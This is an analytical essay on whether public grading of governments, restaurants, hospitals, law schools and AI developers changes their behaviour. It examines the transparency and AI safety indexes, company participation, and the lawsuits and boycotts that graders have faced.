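A bad grade offends a government partly because it thinks somebody chose to give it. If a president suddenly denounces one country's prisons, its government will ask why he picked that country and why he spoke that week. A law could remove both questions by requiring officials to grade every country and publish the results on the same date each year. The grading country's ambassador could then say that Congress required the grades. Kelley and Simmons make part of this argument when they suggest that monitoring all countries can undercut claims that the monitor has unfairly singled one out.

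The trafficking report has all three features, at least formally, and governments still protest, though the protests might have been worse without them. Some of the remaining objections don't depend on who else is in the report. Belize said the United States had no right to judge, and Hong Kong said its grade was wrong and the grader hypocritical.

Grading every country can create a new insult. The French official was offended that France might share a tier with Nigeria, a comparison that wouldn't have come up if the Department had written to France alone.

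Congress can also require the Department to publish a tier for every country, but officials still make the most sensitive decision, which is the choice of tier. The rule that countries can't stay on the watch list indefinitely limits their discretion, but waivers restore it. After the Department spared the Maldives a downgrade, Hong Kong's downgrade could no longer look automatic.

A fixed publication schedule helps only if the grader keeps to it, because governments then have no reason to read anything into the timing. When an edition comes out 100 days late, a government negotiating with Washington that week may reasonably wonder whether the date was deliberate. Governments may wonder the same about the 2024 human-rights reports, which the Trump administration held back and revised.

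The Universal Periodic Review is better evidence for the proposal. It covers every member state on a regular schedule, and attendance has been almost complete. But governments also take turns reviewing each other and nobody receives a grade, so it is hard to say how much of the attendance is due to the rules on coverage and timing. The American refusal also shows that a government that rejects the reviewers themselves can stay away despite these rules.

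The proposal is therefore worth adopting, though its benefit is modest. It removes a country's grounds for complaining that it was singled out, and makes it harder for officials to leave out a friendly country. A private grader of AI developers can't say the law requires it to issue grades, but it can copy the rest of the proposal. It could grade every company whose models pass a published test of capability, set the publication date a year ahead, and refuse to change it for anyone. A company with a poor grade would then have to dispute the standard or the evidence.

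## Whether grades change what companies do

Low trafficking grades probably led some governments to pass laws sooner. A company has a different reason to care about its grade, because a bad one may drive away customers. The best-known test of whether that threat changes what companies do comes from restaurants.

### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. In response, county inspectors began issuing a grade card to every restaurant they visited from January 1998. An A meant a score of 90 or more out of 100, a B 80 to 89, and a C 70 to 79. Below 70, the card showed the score instead of a letter. Some cities made restaurants display the card from the start, while others initially left the choice to the owner.

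Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used inspection scores and tax records for 13,544 restaurants to estimate the effect of grade cards. The average score rose from about 75 to about 90 between 1996 and 1998, but most of the increase came from two changes to the scoring rules, which added about 8 points and 2 points. The cards added an estimated 4.4 points where display was compulsory and 3.3 where it was voluntary, so comparing only the averages would overstate their effect more than threefold.

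Diners noticed the hygiene grade cards. Before the cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene. Once restaurants had to display them, revenue rose by 5.7% at those with an A (nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant) and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C.

Restaurant scores can rise without kitchens getting cleaner, because an inspector may be lenient with an owner who is one point short of an A. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness, which lenient scoring doesn't affect. They estimated that the grade cards reduced these admissions by 20%.

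This last result is in serious doubt, because Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected more data and found that it didn't hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state in the years before the cards, and illness then fell sharply across the region in 1998. The same test showed the same "effect" in other southern counties, although none of them had changed its restaurant grading. A few outbreaks cause the vast majority of these hospital admissions, so in a study of only a few years, the end of an outbreak can easily look like a policy's success. Better designs avoided this error but couldn't reliably detect even a substantial effect.

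Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in the same journal, defending their conclusion that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. But they found a pronounced difference only when they compared Los Angeles with central and northern California. The difference was insignificant relative to the rest of southern California, which is the fairest comparison because those counties went through the same outbreak. The cards might have improved restaurants there too, for instance if chains raised their standards everywhere, but that would need separate evidence.

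The cards therefore probably changed where people ate, but nobody knows whether they prevented illness. The higher inspection scores aren't conclusive evidence that they did, because Daniel Ho found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

The way a grader presents a score also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when Yelp, the restaurant review site, posted San Francisco's hygiene scores, intended purchases at low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to others. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants' pages reduced them by a further 9%, and also made a restaurant less likely to get a second alert. Yelp's users saw the scores while choosing where to eat, whereas a business choosing an AI model has to look for a safety grade.

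### Conditions for a useful grade

The Los Angeles cards had several advantages. A diner who saw a C could walk to the next restaurant. Owners could usually fix the problems that lowered their score, such as food at the wrong temperature (5 points off), cockroaches (3) and a dirty toilet (2). They could also pay $161 for a new inspection, up to once a year. Because most inspections came at random times, owners couldn't easily clean up just for the inspector.

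AI developers can fix some of their low grades just as easily. A company can write and publish a whistleblowing policy within weeks. But if nobody has worked out how to control AI far more capable than humans, no company can get an A for its plan to do so. A low grade on that indicator may still be fair and a useful warning to the public, but the company can't fix the underlying problem unless it is willing to stop building such systems.

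A grade can also do harm if there is an easier way to improve it than doing better work. Suppose a heart surgeon is graded on the share of her patients who die, and she operates on 80 ordinary patients with a 2% risk of death and 20 very sick ones with a 20% risk. Her expected death rate is 5.6%. If she refuses the 20 sickest, it falls to 2%, even though she is no better at surgery. If those 20 people have a 40% risk of death without an operation, four more of them will die on average. A grader could reduce the problem by adjusting for how sick each surgeon's patients were, but a surgeon who doubts the adjustment will still hesitate to take the worst cases. Jin and Leslie cite work by Dranove and others as an example of how more information can leave people worse off.

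An AI developer could do something similar by skipping tests it expects to do badly on. The Future of Life Institute partly prevents this by giving credit for testing, but a company could still choose easy tests. A better indicator would require every company to run the same difficult tests, with outsiders choosing the questions shortly beforehand.

Audits of face-recognition software came closer to this. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* recounts how Buolamwini and Gebru tested systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii in 2017 and found that they worked much less well for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, Raji and Buolamwini tested the same three companies, along with Amazon and Kairos. The original three had considerably reduced the gaps between groups, while Amazon and Kairos had gaps about as large as the original three had in 2017.

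This is fairly good evidence that the first audit caused the improvement. If better technology had been narrowing the gaps across the industry, Amazon and Kairos should have improved too. Five companies is a small sample, and the first three might have been more willing to improve for other reasons. But the companies also had a clear remedy, and they couldn't get a better result just by publishing a policy.

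### Three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most useful record of how AI developers respond to repeated scoring. The Stanford team gives each company a point for each of 100 pieces of information it discloses. These cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power; the model itself, including its risks; and how people use it after release.

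| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Lowest score | 12 | 33 | 14 |
| Indicators | The original 100 | The same 100 | 55 new, 36 revised, 9 unchanged |
| Source of the evidence | The team's search of public documents | Reports from all 14 companies | Reports from 7 companies; the team's search for the other 6 |

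The team changed its method in both 2024 and 2025, so the rise in scores in 2024 and the fall in 2025 don't necessarily mean that companies became more open and then less so. In 2024 the team stopped searching for information and asked the companies to supply it. On average, each company disclosed something new on 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to its score, about two-thirds of the 21-point rise. Much of the rise therefore came from companies answering questions that nobody had asked them in this form before.

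Some of the new information was substantial. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its first model card for the model under review. Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. In other cases, a company gained points for clarifying that a question didn't apply to it. The average score on questions about the people who label training data rose from 17% to 50%, largely because more companies said they didn't use outside workers for this.

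OpenAI's score rose by only one point. Its only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool wasn't accurate enough. The disclosure was useful and presumably deserved the point, but OpenAI earned it by admitting a failure, so a higher transparency score doesn't necessarily mean better practice.

The Stanford team modeled a test of its own influence on the face-recognition audits. If the 2023 scores had pushed companies to disclose more, the companies scored that year should have been ahead of newcomers in 2024. The eight companies scored in both years gained 19 points on average, but the six newcomers scored only about one point below them. Being asked for a report may therefore have mattered more than having been scored before. The comparison isn't decisive, because the newcomers could read the 2023 indicators and prepare. Three of the six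 newcomers had also released open models, compared with three of the eight other companies, and developers of open models tend to score higher.

### How much of the fall in 2025 was real

In 2025 the team made several indicators harder to meet. Before, a company could earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do, even if the description was too broad to be useful. Now it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. Other changes made points easier to earn. For example, a company had to list only its five largest data sources instead of all of them. The team also scored six companies that hadn't submitted reports, and their scores were about half those of the others.

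Looking only at the six companies scored every time removes one source of confusion:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average | 36 | 54 | 43 |

(*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives two different 2025 scores for Anthropic and for Meta. The ones here fit its published average.)

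All six companies' scores fell in 2025, but their average was 7 points higher than in 2023. AI21 Labs accounts for nearly all of that gain. The other five averaged 38 in 2023 and 38 again in 2025, after two years of public scoring. Meta and OpenAI went from the top of this group to the bottom.

Some companies clearly did become more secretive, in ways that a tougher marking scheme can't explain. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft as the supplier of its computing power, and AI21 Labs said it trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (fragments of text). In 2025 neither company disclosed the same information about its newer model. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, although its report on Llama 2 had listed the kinds of harmful output the company tried to prevent.

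The companies usually had a reason to withhold information that mattered more to them than a few points on an index. Anthropic called the information proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google said that precise figures for computing power could help competitors work out its methods, and that details of its training data could help people poison it. The Stanford team adds that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data. Such a description might be used as evidence against the company.

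Security for model weights is a more encouraging example. Wang and colleagues found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about it by the end of 2024, whereas 8 of the 13 companies in the 2025 index had published something. The Stanford team says that its index led some of them to make new disclosures. The two counts cover different groups of companies and use different standards, and the team is judging its own influence. Still, companies seem more willing to disclose when a grader asks only for details that wouldn't help someone steal the weights.

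### Earning points without doing better

Graders want companies to learn what earns points, as long as earning them requires something worthwhile. The Stanford team gave companies sample answers in 2025, and IBM copied the format of almost all of them and scored 95 out of 100. Copying the format isn't gaming if IBM's answers are true, since standard formats also make companies easier to compare. But a company without the staff to write 100 answers in that format could be just as open as IBM and score lower.

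Companies can also raise their scores by arguing with the grader. After seeing their first marks in 2025, companies clarified or updated an average of 18.9 disclosures each. Their scores rose by an average of 9.7 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19. Many of these changes put new facts on the public record, which is the purpose of the index. But part of the gap between two companies' scores may reflect how many hours their staff spent on the exercise.

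One rule goes further and now lets a company earn the point for information it doesn't have, if it says so and names the organisation that does. This is fair to a developer whose cloud provider won't reveal how much energy it used. It may also help explain how Writer scored 100% on usage data, even though it told the team that it lacked key information about how its customers use its models. A reader who saw only the score would think that Writer had disclosed how people use its models.

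A grader could avoid this confusion by giving "we don't know" its own label instead of a full point. The company would lose nothing by being honest, and readers could see where information was missing.

### The AI Safety Index from edition to edition

The Future of Life Institute grades practices as well as disclosure, so its scores should be better evidence of whether companies have become safer. It has published four editions, starting with one on six companies in November 2024. Anthropic scored 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66 in the last three, which is no change at all for practical purposes. The two latest editions allow a wider comparison:

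| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | -0.01 | Both times |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | -0.03 | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | -0.07 | Both times |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | 2026 only |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | -0.24 | Both times |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | -0.11 | Neither time |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | -0.52 | 2025 only |
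| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | -0.55 | Neither time |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | | Not in 2026 |

The average for the eight companies graded both times fell from 1.56 to 1.39. Including Mistral lowers the 2026 average to 1.27, so about two-fifths of the fall from 1.56 to 1.27 comes from adding a company. The institute also used two more indicators and one fewer reviewer in 2026, so the small declines among the highest-graded companies mean little, unlike the half-point falls at xAI and DeepSeek.

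Meta started answering the survey and its grade rose, while xAI stopped answering and its grade fell. This could mean that answering gets a company a better grade, or that a company that is improving is more willing to answer. DeepSeek's grade fell the most even though it didn't answer either time, so the survey can't be the whole explanation.

The Future of Life Institute's recommendations are a more direct test, because in each edition it tells every company what to improve. In winter 2025 the institute told Anthropic to replace its qualitative danger thresholds with quantitative ones, and told OpenAI and Google DeepMind to make their thresholds measurable. It told Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to publish a whistleblowing policy. In summer 2026 it repeated all of this advice, in some cases almost word for word. Seven months is long enough to publish a whistleblowing policy, though short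 for rewriting a safety framework.

The pledge to pause near a danger threshold may be the most important commitment in the companies' frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or dropped it, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

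These four companies hold the top four places in the 2026 index. Their grades for safety frameworks, the domain that covers such pledges, hardly suffered:

| Company | Safety frameworks, winter 2025 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |

Anthropic and Meta got better grades for frameworks that promised less on pausing. A reasonable explanation is that companies had also made their frameworks more detailed, and the panel had to weigh everything in them. But a company looking at these results would conclude that adding detail can make up for withdrawing a central promise. The institute could prevent this by treating some commitments as essential and capping a company's framework grade at C if it withdraws one.

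The grades were too weak to stop four companies from giving up a burdensome commitment when they were worried about falling behind rivals. The grades may still have had some effect, because without them the companies might have dropped the pledges earlier or more completely.

### Who acts on the grades

The most convincing evidence that the grades have an audience concerns business customers. Some developers told the Stanford team that they took part in the 2024 index because customers had asked how transparent their products were. The 2025 scores fit this account. The four developers that mainly serve other businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30. Unlike someone using a chatbot to plan a holiday, a bank that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of that model's risks, so it has a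 reason to ask about the training data.

Customers may not be the only reason for the gap, since Amazon also sells mainly to businesses but scored only 39. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs are not competing to build the most powerful models, so they may also have fewer secrets that rivals want.

Governments are also large customers, and an agency could refuse to buy a model unless its developer disclosed certain facts. This would not require a new law. Investors might care about the grades if they expect accidents or lawsuits to cost a company money. However, individual indicators would be a better guide to that cost than an overall grade that mixes watermarking, survey answers and existential safety.

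The best evidence of influence would be a company saying that it changed a practice because of a grade. Tegmark has said that the institute's survey is affecting companies' internal discussions, but this is weaker evidence because it comes from the grader and he named no particular change. He also told Axios that more than half of the companies took part in the latest survey, after very little interest at the beginning, and that this "shows that they care". Five companies answered in each of the last two editions, but the addition of Mistral raised the number graded from eight to nine, so the share that answered fell.

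Researchers could ask companies whether grades influenced them, as Kogen (2022) did for Ranking Digital Rights, an index that in 2018 compared the privacy and free-expression policies of 26 large technology companies. She read the index's internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil-society groups, among others, and concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies. Interviewees may exaggerate because saying they listen to criticism makes them look good. But an employee can describe a particular meeting at which managers discussed a score and changed a policy, and colleagues can confirm or deny that account.

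### Separating the grade from everything else

New laws make the effect of AI grades especially hard to measure. The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, with penalties from August 2026, and several American states passed their own laws. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute counts it as progress that Google DeepMind added manipulation to the risks its safety framework covers. The Stanford team had already linked this change to the EU's Code of Practice, which names manipulation as a risk. A company that makes a change to satisfy a regulator can get a better grade for it, and the grader may then think the grade caused the change.

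The same confusion could affect the next transparency index. EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the Stanford team designed its 2025 indicators to match the official template. The team expects the law to raise scores from 2026. Matching the template is sensible for measuring openness, but it makes those indicators nearly useless for measuring the influence of the index.

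Chance can also make a grade look effective. Companies with unusually low or high scores tend to score closer to the average next time, even if the grades have no influence on them. Of the six companies scored in every edition, Amazon and AI21 Labs had the lowest scores in 2023 and gained the most afterwards, while Meta and OpenAI had the highest and lost the most. Chance probably doesn't explain all of changes this large, but someone who looked only at the lowest scorers would overestimate how well public embarrassment works.

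A randomised experiment would deal with both problems. There are too few AI developers to grade half and leave the rest alone, but a grader could randomise individual indicators. In the 2025 transparency index, the 13 companies together missed 771 of a possible 1,300 points. The Stanford team could have divided the missed points at random, published one half, kept the other private for a year, and then rechecked them all using public documents. A new law should affect both halves about equally.

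Suppose companies then fixed 10% of the published gaps and 6% of the private ones, or about 39 and 23. Publication would account for roughly 16 improvements. That difference would barely be distinguishable from chance, and only if the improvements were independent. But one decision by OpenAI's lawyers could affect ten indicators at once, so the grader would need to repeat the experiment over several years.

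The experiment could still understate the index's effect, since a company might read the list of indicators, guess which ones it failed, and fix some of the private gaps as well. It could also overstate the effect if the company moved staff from the private gaps to the published ones. The index covers only disclosure, so a grader who wanted to know about safety would have to check practices directly, as the engineering colleges in Gujarat did when they measured the pollution again.

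## When companies refuse to take part, retaliate or sue

A company that dislikes its grade can stop answering the grader's questions or take the grader to court instead of changing its practices. Law schools, employers and hospitals have tried one or the other against graders much better established than those that grade AI developers.

### Law schools leave a ranking

U.S. News & World Report ranks American law schools every year, and the schools used to supply much of the data. On 16 November 2022 Yale Law School, which had come first in every edition, announced that it would stop taking part. Harvard joined it the same day, and by 19 November six of the fourteen most prestigious schools had refused, according to TaxProf Blog's *Updated U.S. News Law School Rankings Boycott Scorecard*. Above the Law reports that dozens of schools eventually withdrew.

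The top law schools that boycotted the US News rankings objected that the ranking discouraged them from supporting students who wanted public-interest careers. ABA Journal's *More top law schools boycott US News rankings* found that some lower-ranked schools were more reluctant to leave. Applicants already know of Yale, but a less famous school may need a good rank to attract them.

U.S. News kept ranking the law schools that withdrew by turning to data that schools report to their accreditor, the American Bar Association, according to 2Civility's *U.S. News & World Report amends law school rankings amid boycott*. By The Harvard Crimson's figures, it also cut the weight of entrance-test scores from 11.25% to 5% and that of undergraduate grades from 8.75% to 4%. A school that admitted a promising future public defender with weaker scores or grades would now be penalized less in the rankings.

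Yale still refused to take part. Its dean said that seeing how U.S. News made decisions had "only cemented our decision", according to ABA Journal's *US News changes its rankings system amid boycotts*. An admissions consultant expected more schools to leave, because the ranking no longer depended on any information they submitted.

So U.S. News lost little of the data it needed, because schools can't easily refuse their accreditor. The greater loss was the schools' help in improving the ranking. U.S. News said that some of their concerns, such as how to count need-based aid and help with repaying loans, would take "additional time and collaboration", but many of the schools best placed to help had just withdrawn. It also lost some legitimacy, since readers can't tell whether it changed the formula because the critics were right or because they were famous.

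### Employers leave an equality index

The Human Rights Campaign, an LGBTQ advocacy group, has scored employers' policies in its Corporate Equality Index since 2002. In the 2026 edition, the number of Fortune 500 companies taking part fell from 377 to 131, according to Hotspots Magazine's *More than half of Fortune 500 abandon HRC LGBTQ survey* (2026). Yet Parisi (2026), in *Human Rights Campaign's equality index sees a 65% decline in Fortune 500*, reports that 1,450 businesses took part in total, about as many as the year before. The index lost many well-known companies, but if both counts use the same definition, roughly 250 companies outside the Fortune 500 must have joined.

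Many of the companies that left hold federal contracts. The Trump administration opposes corporate diversity programmes, so even a contractor that had always received a perfect score had a reason to avoid the index. Other companies may have resented the index all along. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Corporate Equality Scorecard Nobody Asked for Is Finally in Retreat* likens it to a "protection racket" in which companies took part because they feared public shaming. Both explanations could be true, but if the second is, the earlier cooperation was never a sign of the index's legitimacy.

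The Human Rights Campaign found that companies had kept or expanded the policies it measures, with no decline on any criterion. This finding may be misleading if it covers only companies that still report. Suppose ten companies offer a benefit, and four of them drop it and leave the survey. The remaining six all offer it, so the survey still shows 100%, although the true figure has fallen to 60%.

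This grader also has no accreditor to turn to. It can read a company's published anti-discrimination policy, but probably not the details of its health plan. It could instead survey employees without the employer's permission. Todd, in *New HRC Foundation Research Underscores Strength and Strain of Moment*, reports that 54% of workers at organisations that had scaled back diversity efforts described stigma or bias in the past year. To support a grade, though, a survey would need many respondents at each company.

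Graders of AI developers are somewhere between these two cases. Laws such as California's SB 53 require large developers to publish safety frameworks, so graders can read those without the companies' help. But no law requires companies to publish everything the Future of Life Institute asks about in its survey.

### Hospitals sue over their grades

The Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit, gives American hospitals letter grades for safety, using government data and a voluntary survey. In spring 2025 it gave three Fs and two Ds to five hospitals in the Palm Beach area of Florida, all owned by Tenet Healthcare. The hospitals had not taken part in the survey, and they sued Leapfrog on 30 April 2025.

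Leapfrog had always graded hospitals that didn't answer its survey, using other measures in place of the missing answers. In 2024 it began automatically giving these hospitals the lowest scores. Judge Donald Middlebrooks found that this made a passing grade "almost impossible" for them, according to Healthcare Dive, and wrote that the alternative scoring measures "became punishing."

On 6 March 2026 Middlebrooks ruled for the hospitals, holding that Leapfrog had broken Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Leapfrog Barred from Grading Five Florida Hospitals* (2026) quotes his view that the method "has no scientific basis, unfairly penalizes nonparticipating hospitals, and misrepresents hospital safety". He barred Leapfrog from using it to grade the five hospitals.

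I think his main point is right. A patient who sees an F assumes that the hospital is dangerous, but under this method the hospital may have received it largely because it didn't fill in a survey. Leapfrog could have made the difference clear by grading the hospital on government data and printing "declined our survey" next to the grade. The hospitals may still be unsafe, since a flawed method doesn't prove that they deserved better grades, and hospitals with good records usually have less reason to sue.

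Leapfrog's chief executive, Leah Binder, warned that "ratings everywhere are potentially at risk now", naming Amazon, Moody's and Yelp among others, according to WUSF (2026), a Florida public radio station. This seems exaggerated, because one trial judge applied one state's law to an unusual practice, and other judges don't have to follow him. But the sums involved should worry any small grader, since a tenth of the legal fees the hospitals requested would shut down a project like AI Lab Watch. The hospitals asked for $10.5 million in May, which Leapfrog called "grotesquely inflated", according to Law360's *Good Samaritan Medical Center, Inc. et al v. The Leapfrog Group*.

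Leapfrog has appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit (The Leapfrog Group, *Notice of Appeal*, 2026). In the latest ruling, on 17 June, a judge probably rejected a request to the trial court, which would leave the appeal undecided. WUSF's *Federal judge denies Leapfrog Group's appeal of decision on hospital safety grades* (2026) calls the ruling the denial of an appeal, but a single judge wouldn't normally decide an appeal to the Eleventh Circuit. Leapfrog has meanwhile changed how it grades hospitals.

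The Future of Life Institute once penalised silence too. In its *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), companies that chose not to engage with its survey lost one grade step in the transparency and communication domain, which took at most 0.07 off their overall score. This penalty is much easier to defend than Leapfrog's method because it was small, and the institute announced it openly and applied it where silence was relevant.

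The institute faces greater legal risk from the Fs it gives for governance to companies that disclose little. It could argue that a free report isn't the "trade or commerce" that the Florida law covers, but labeling those grades as based on little evidence would be safer.

### What a company must prove to win a defamation case

A company that objects to its grade can also sue for defamation, the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation. These cases are hard to win under American law for three main reasons.

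The statement must be one of fact. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the Supreme Court held that writers can't protect themselves just by adding "in my opinion", because an opinion may imply a fact. But a writer isn't liable for a statement that can't be proven true or false and doesn't imply one that can. A court can check whether a company has a whistleblowing policy, but not whether the policy deserves a C or a D.

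A grader's legal risk also depends on whether it discloses the evidence behind a grade. If it publishes accurate facts and bases a low grade on them, readers can see how it reached the grade and reject it if they disagree. If it hints at secret evidence, readers will assume that the evidence is damning, and the company can sue over that implication.

Finally, the company must show that the grader was at fault. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later cases, a public figure has to prove "actual malice", which means that the writer published the statement knowing it was false or having serious doubts about it, whatever the writer's motive. A private plaintiff usually has to prove only carelessness. The largest AI developers would probably count as public figures in a dispute about AI safety, but a small start-up might not.

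*Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984) shows how much the actual malice standard protects a grader who chooses words badly. In 1970 the magazine *Consumer Reports* reviewed a Bose loudspeaker and wrote that the sound of individual instruments tended to wander "about the room". Bose sued. The trial judge found that the sound actually moved along the wall between the two speakers, and that the engineer responsible for the review must have known this. The appeals court overturned his decision and the Supreme Court agreed, reasoning that the engineer's inaccurate description of an odd experience didn't prove he had knowingly lied. The Court also told appeals judges to examine the evidence of actual malice for themselves in such cases instead of deferring to the trial judge. Consumers Union won about fourteen years after it published the review.

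*ZL Technologies v. Gartner*, which began in 2009, is closer to a dispute over grades. Gartner, a research company, sorts technology suppliers into four groups on a chart it calls the Magic Quadrant. It put ZL, which sold software for archiving e-mail, among the "niche players", the least flattering group. ZL said its product was better than those of higher-placed rivals and that it had lost sales because of the placement. It also pointed out that Gartner promoted its research as objective. The judge dismissed the case because the placement was an opinion that nobody could prove false.

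Here is how these rules would apply to some things a grader might write about an AI developer:

| Statement | Could a court find it false? | Risk to the grader |
|---|---|---|
| "We found no published safety framework." | Yes, but only if the grader did find one | Very low |
| "The company has no safety framework." | Yes, if an unpublished one exists | Higher |
| "Its safety practices deserve an F, for the reasons below." | Not the grade, only the reasons | Low if the reasons are accurate |
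| "It deserves an F, for reasons we can't disclose." | Perhaps, because readers will imagine the reasons | Higher |
| "It knowingly released a dangerous model." | Yes | High without strong evidence |

A grader should therefore say exactly what it looked for and what it found, link each damaging claim to a document, and keep notes showing why it believed the claim at the time. It should also correct mistakes quickly. If OpenAI told the institute that the Summer 2026 index has Google DeepMind's answer under OpenAI's name, and the institute repeated the mistake in the next edition, it could no longer say that it didn't know.

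The Tenet hospitals avoided most of these obstacles by suing under consumer-protection law. They had to persuade the judge that the grading was unfair or likely to mislead the public, but they did not have to show that Leapfrog knew its grades were wrong. An obvious question for the appeal is whether the First Amendment allows a state to treat published grades this way. A grader that defends its grades as opinions should be careful about advertising them as scientific measurements.

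### When the government goes after the grader

Governments can also make grading expensive. NewsGuard rates how reliable news websites are, and advertisers use its ratings to decide where to place their ads. Some conservatives think it treats their outlets unfairly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency for competition and consumer protection, demanded documents from NewsGuard as part of an investigation into advertising. The agency also attached a condition to its settlement over the merger of two giant advertising companies, Omnicom and IPG. According to Law360's *NewsGuard Technologies v. Federal Trade Commission et al*, NewsGuard says the condition bars the companies from doing business with it.

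NewsGuard sued the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on 6 February 2026. Its lawyers at FIRE (2026), a free-speech organisation, say the FTC has attacked NewsGuard for almost a year because it dislikes the company's ratings. The FTC replied that it was investigating collusion among advertisers, and that NewsGuard couldn't show retaliation and had misrepresented remarks by the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson.

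The FTC then withdrew its demand for documents through a settlement. NewsGuard responded in a filing that withdrawing it this way had only compounded the harm. The next day, Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to halt the agency's actions while the case continued. According to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, NewsGuard's lawyer said the judge found no proof of irreparable harm but left NewsGuard free to ask again. NewsGuard appealed immediately. MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026) reports that by 30 June it had asked the appeals court to reverse her decision.

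*A First Amendment Win*, a comment by the think tank R Street Institute, treats the withdrawal as a victory for free speech. It relies on the Supreme Court's decision in *NRA v. Vullo*, which held that officials may not use their regulatory powers to pressure others into suppressing speech the officials dislike. I'm less sure that NewsGuard has won much, because withdrawing the demand doesn't by itself bring back lost customers, and Friedrich's refusal didn't settle whether the agency had retaliated.

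Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, did better in a similar case. After it reported that major brands' ads were appearing beside pro-Nazi posts on the social platform X, the FTC ordered it to hand over internal records. A judge found that the agency was retaliating and blocked the demand in August 2025. An appeals court upheld the block that October, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker.

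These cases show that a grader can be harmed even if it follows good defamation practice. NewsGuard could publish the grounds for every rating and still have to pay lawyers, and it can lose customers because of a condition on someone else's merger, without a court ever considering whether a rating was accurate. The Future of Life Institute doesn't sell its grades, so it has no customers to lose in this way, but a government could put pressure on its donors. I know of no case in which a government has done so over an AI grade.

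### Who answers the AI survey

The Future of Life Institute's survey offers the best test of whether AI developers withhold information from a grader after it publishes their grades. It has now sent out four:

| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sent links only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Sent links only | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Declined | Yes | Yes | Yes |
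| Meta | Sent links only | No | No | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | No | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | No |
| **Answered** | **2 of 6** | **3 of 7** | **5 of 8** | **5 of 9** |

Four companies started answering the institute's surveys after it had graded them at least once, and one stopped. If publishing grades had seriously damaged cooperation, one would expect more companies to have stopped than started. OpenAI refused to give any information in 2024, got a D+, and has answered every survey since. Meta got an F in 2024 and began answering two years later. The three leading developers now answer even though none has ever received better than a C+.

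Some of the increase in participation has nothing to do with the grades. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) used a survey of 34 questions, down from 85 in the first survey, which may have helped to bring in OpenAI. The shorter survey can't explain why Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined in the next edition, since the questions stayed the same. Companies also earn credit for answering, and answering has become less work because new laws require some of them to put their safety practices in writing anyway.

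The institute has also slightly overstated its progress. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), a press release for the winter 2025 edition, states that five leading companies took part in the survey "for the first time". Three of the five had answered before, so this is true only in the sense that five had never answered in the same edition.

The top law schools were the first to leave the U.S. News ranking, whereas the top companies have stayed in this one. This may be because Yale doesn't need U.S. News to attract students, while an AI developer may find it useful to show governments and business customers that outsiders rate it above its rivals. A C+ looks mediocre on its own but better next to several Fs. If that is the reason, the institute may be more likely to lose a top company by ranking it below a competitor than by giving the whole industry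 bad grades.

DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have never answered. Mistral has publicly criticised the index for misjudging open models, but that doesn't explain why it hasn't answered, since it could have made the same argument in a reply.

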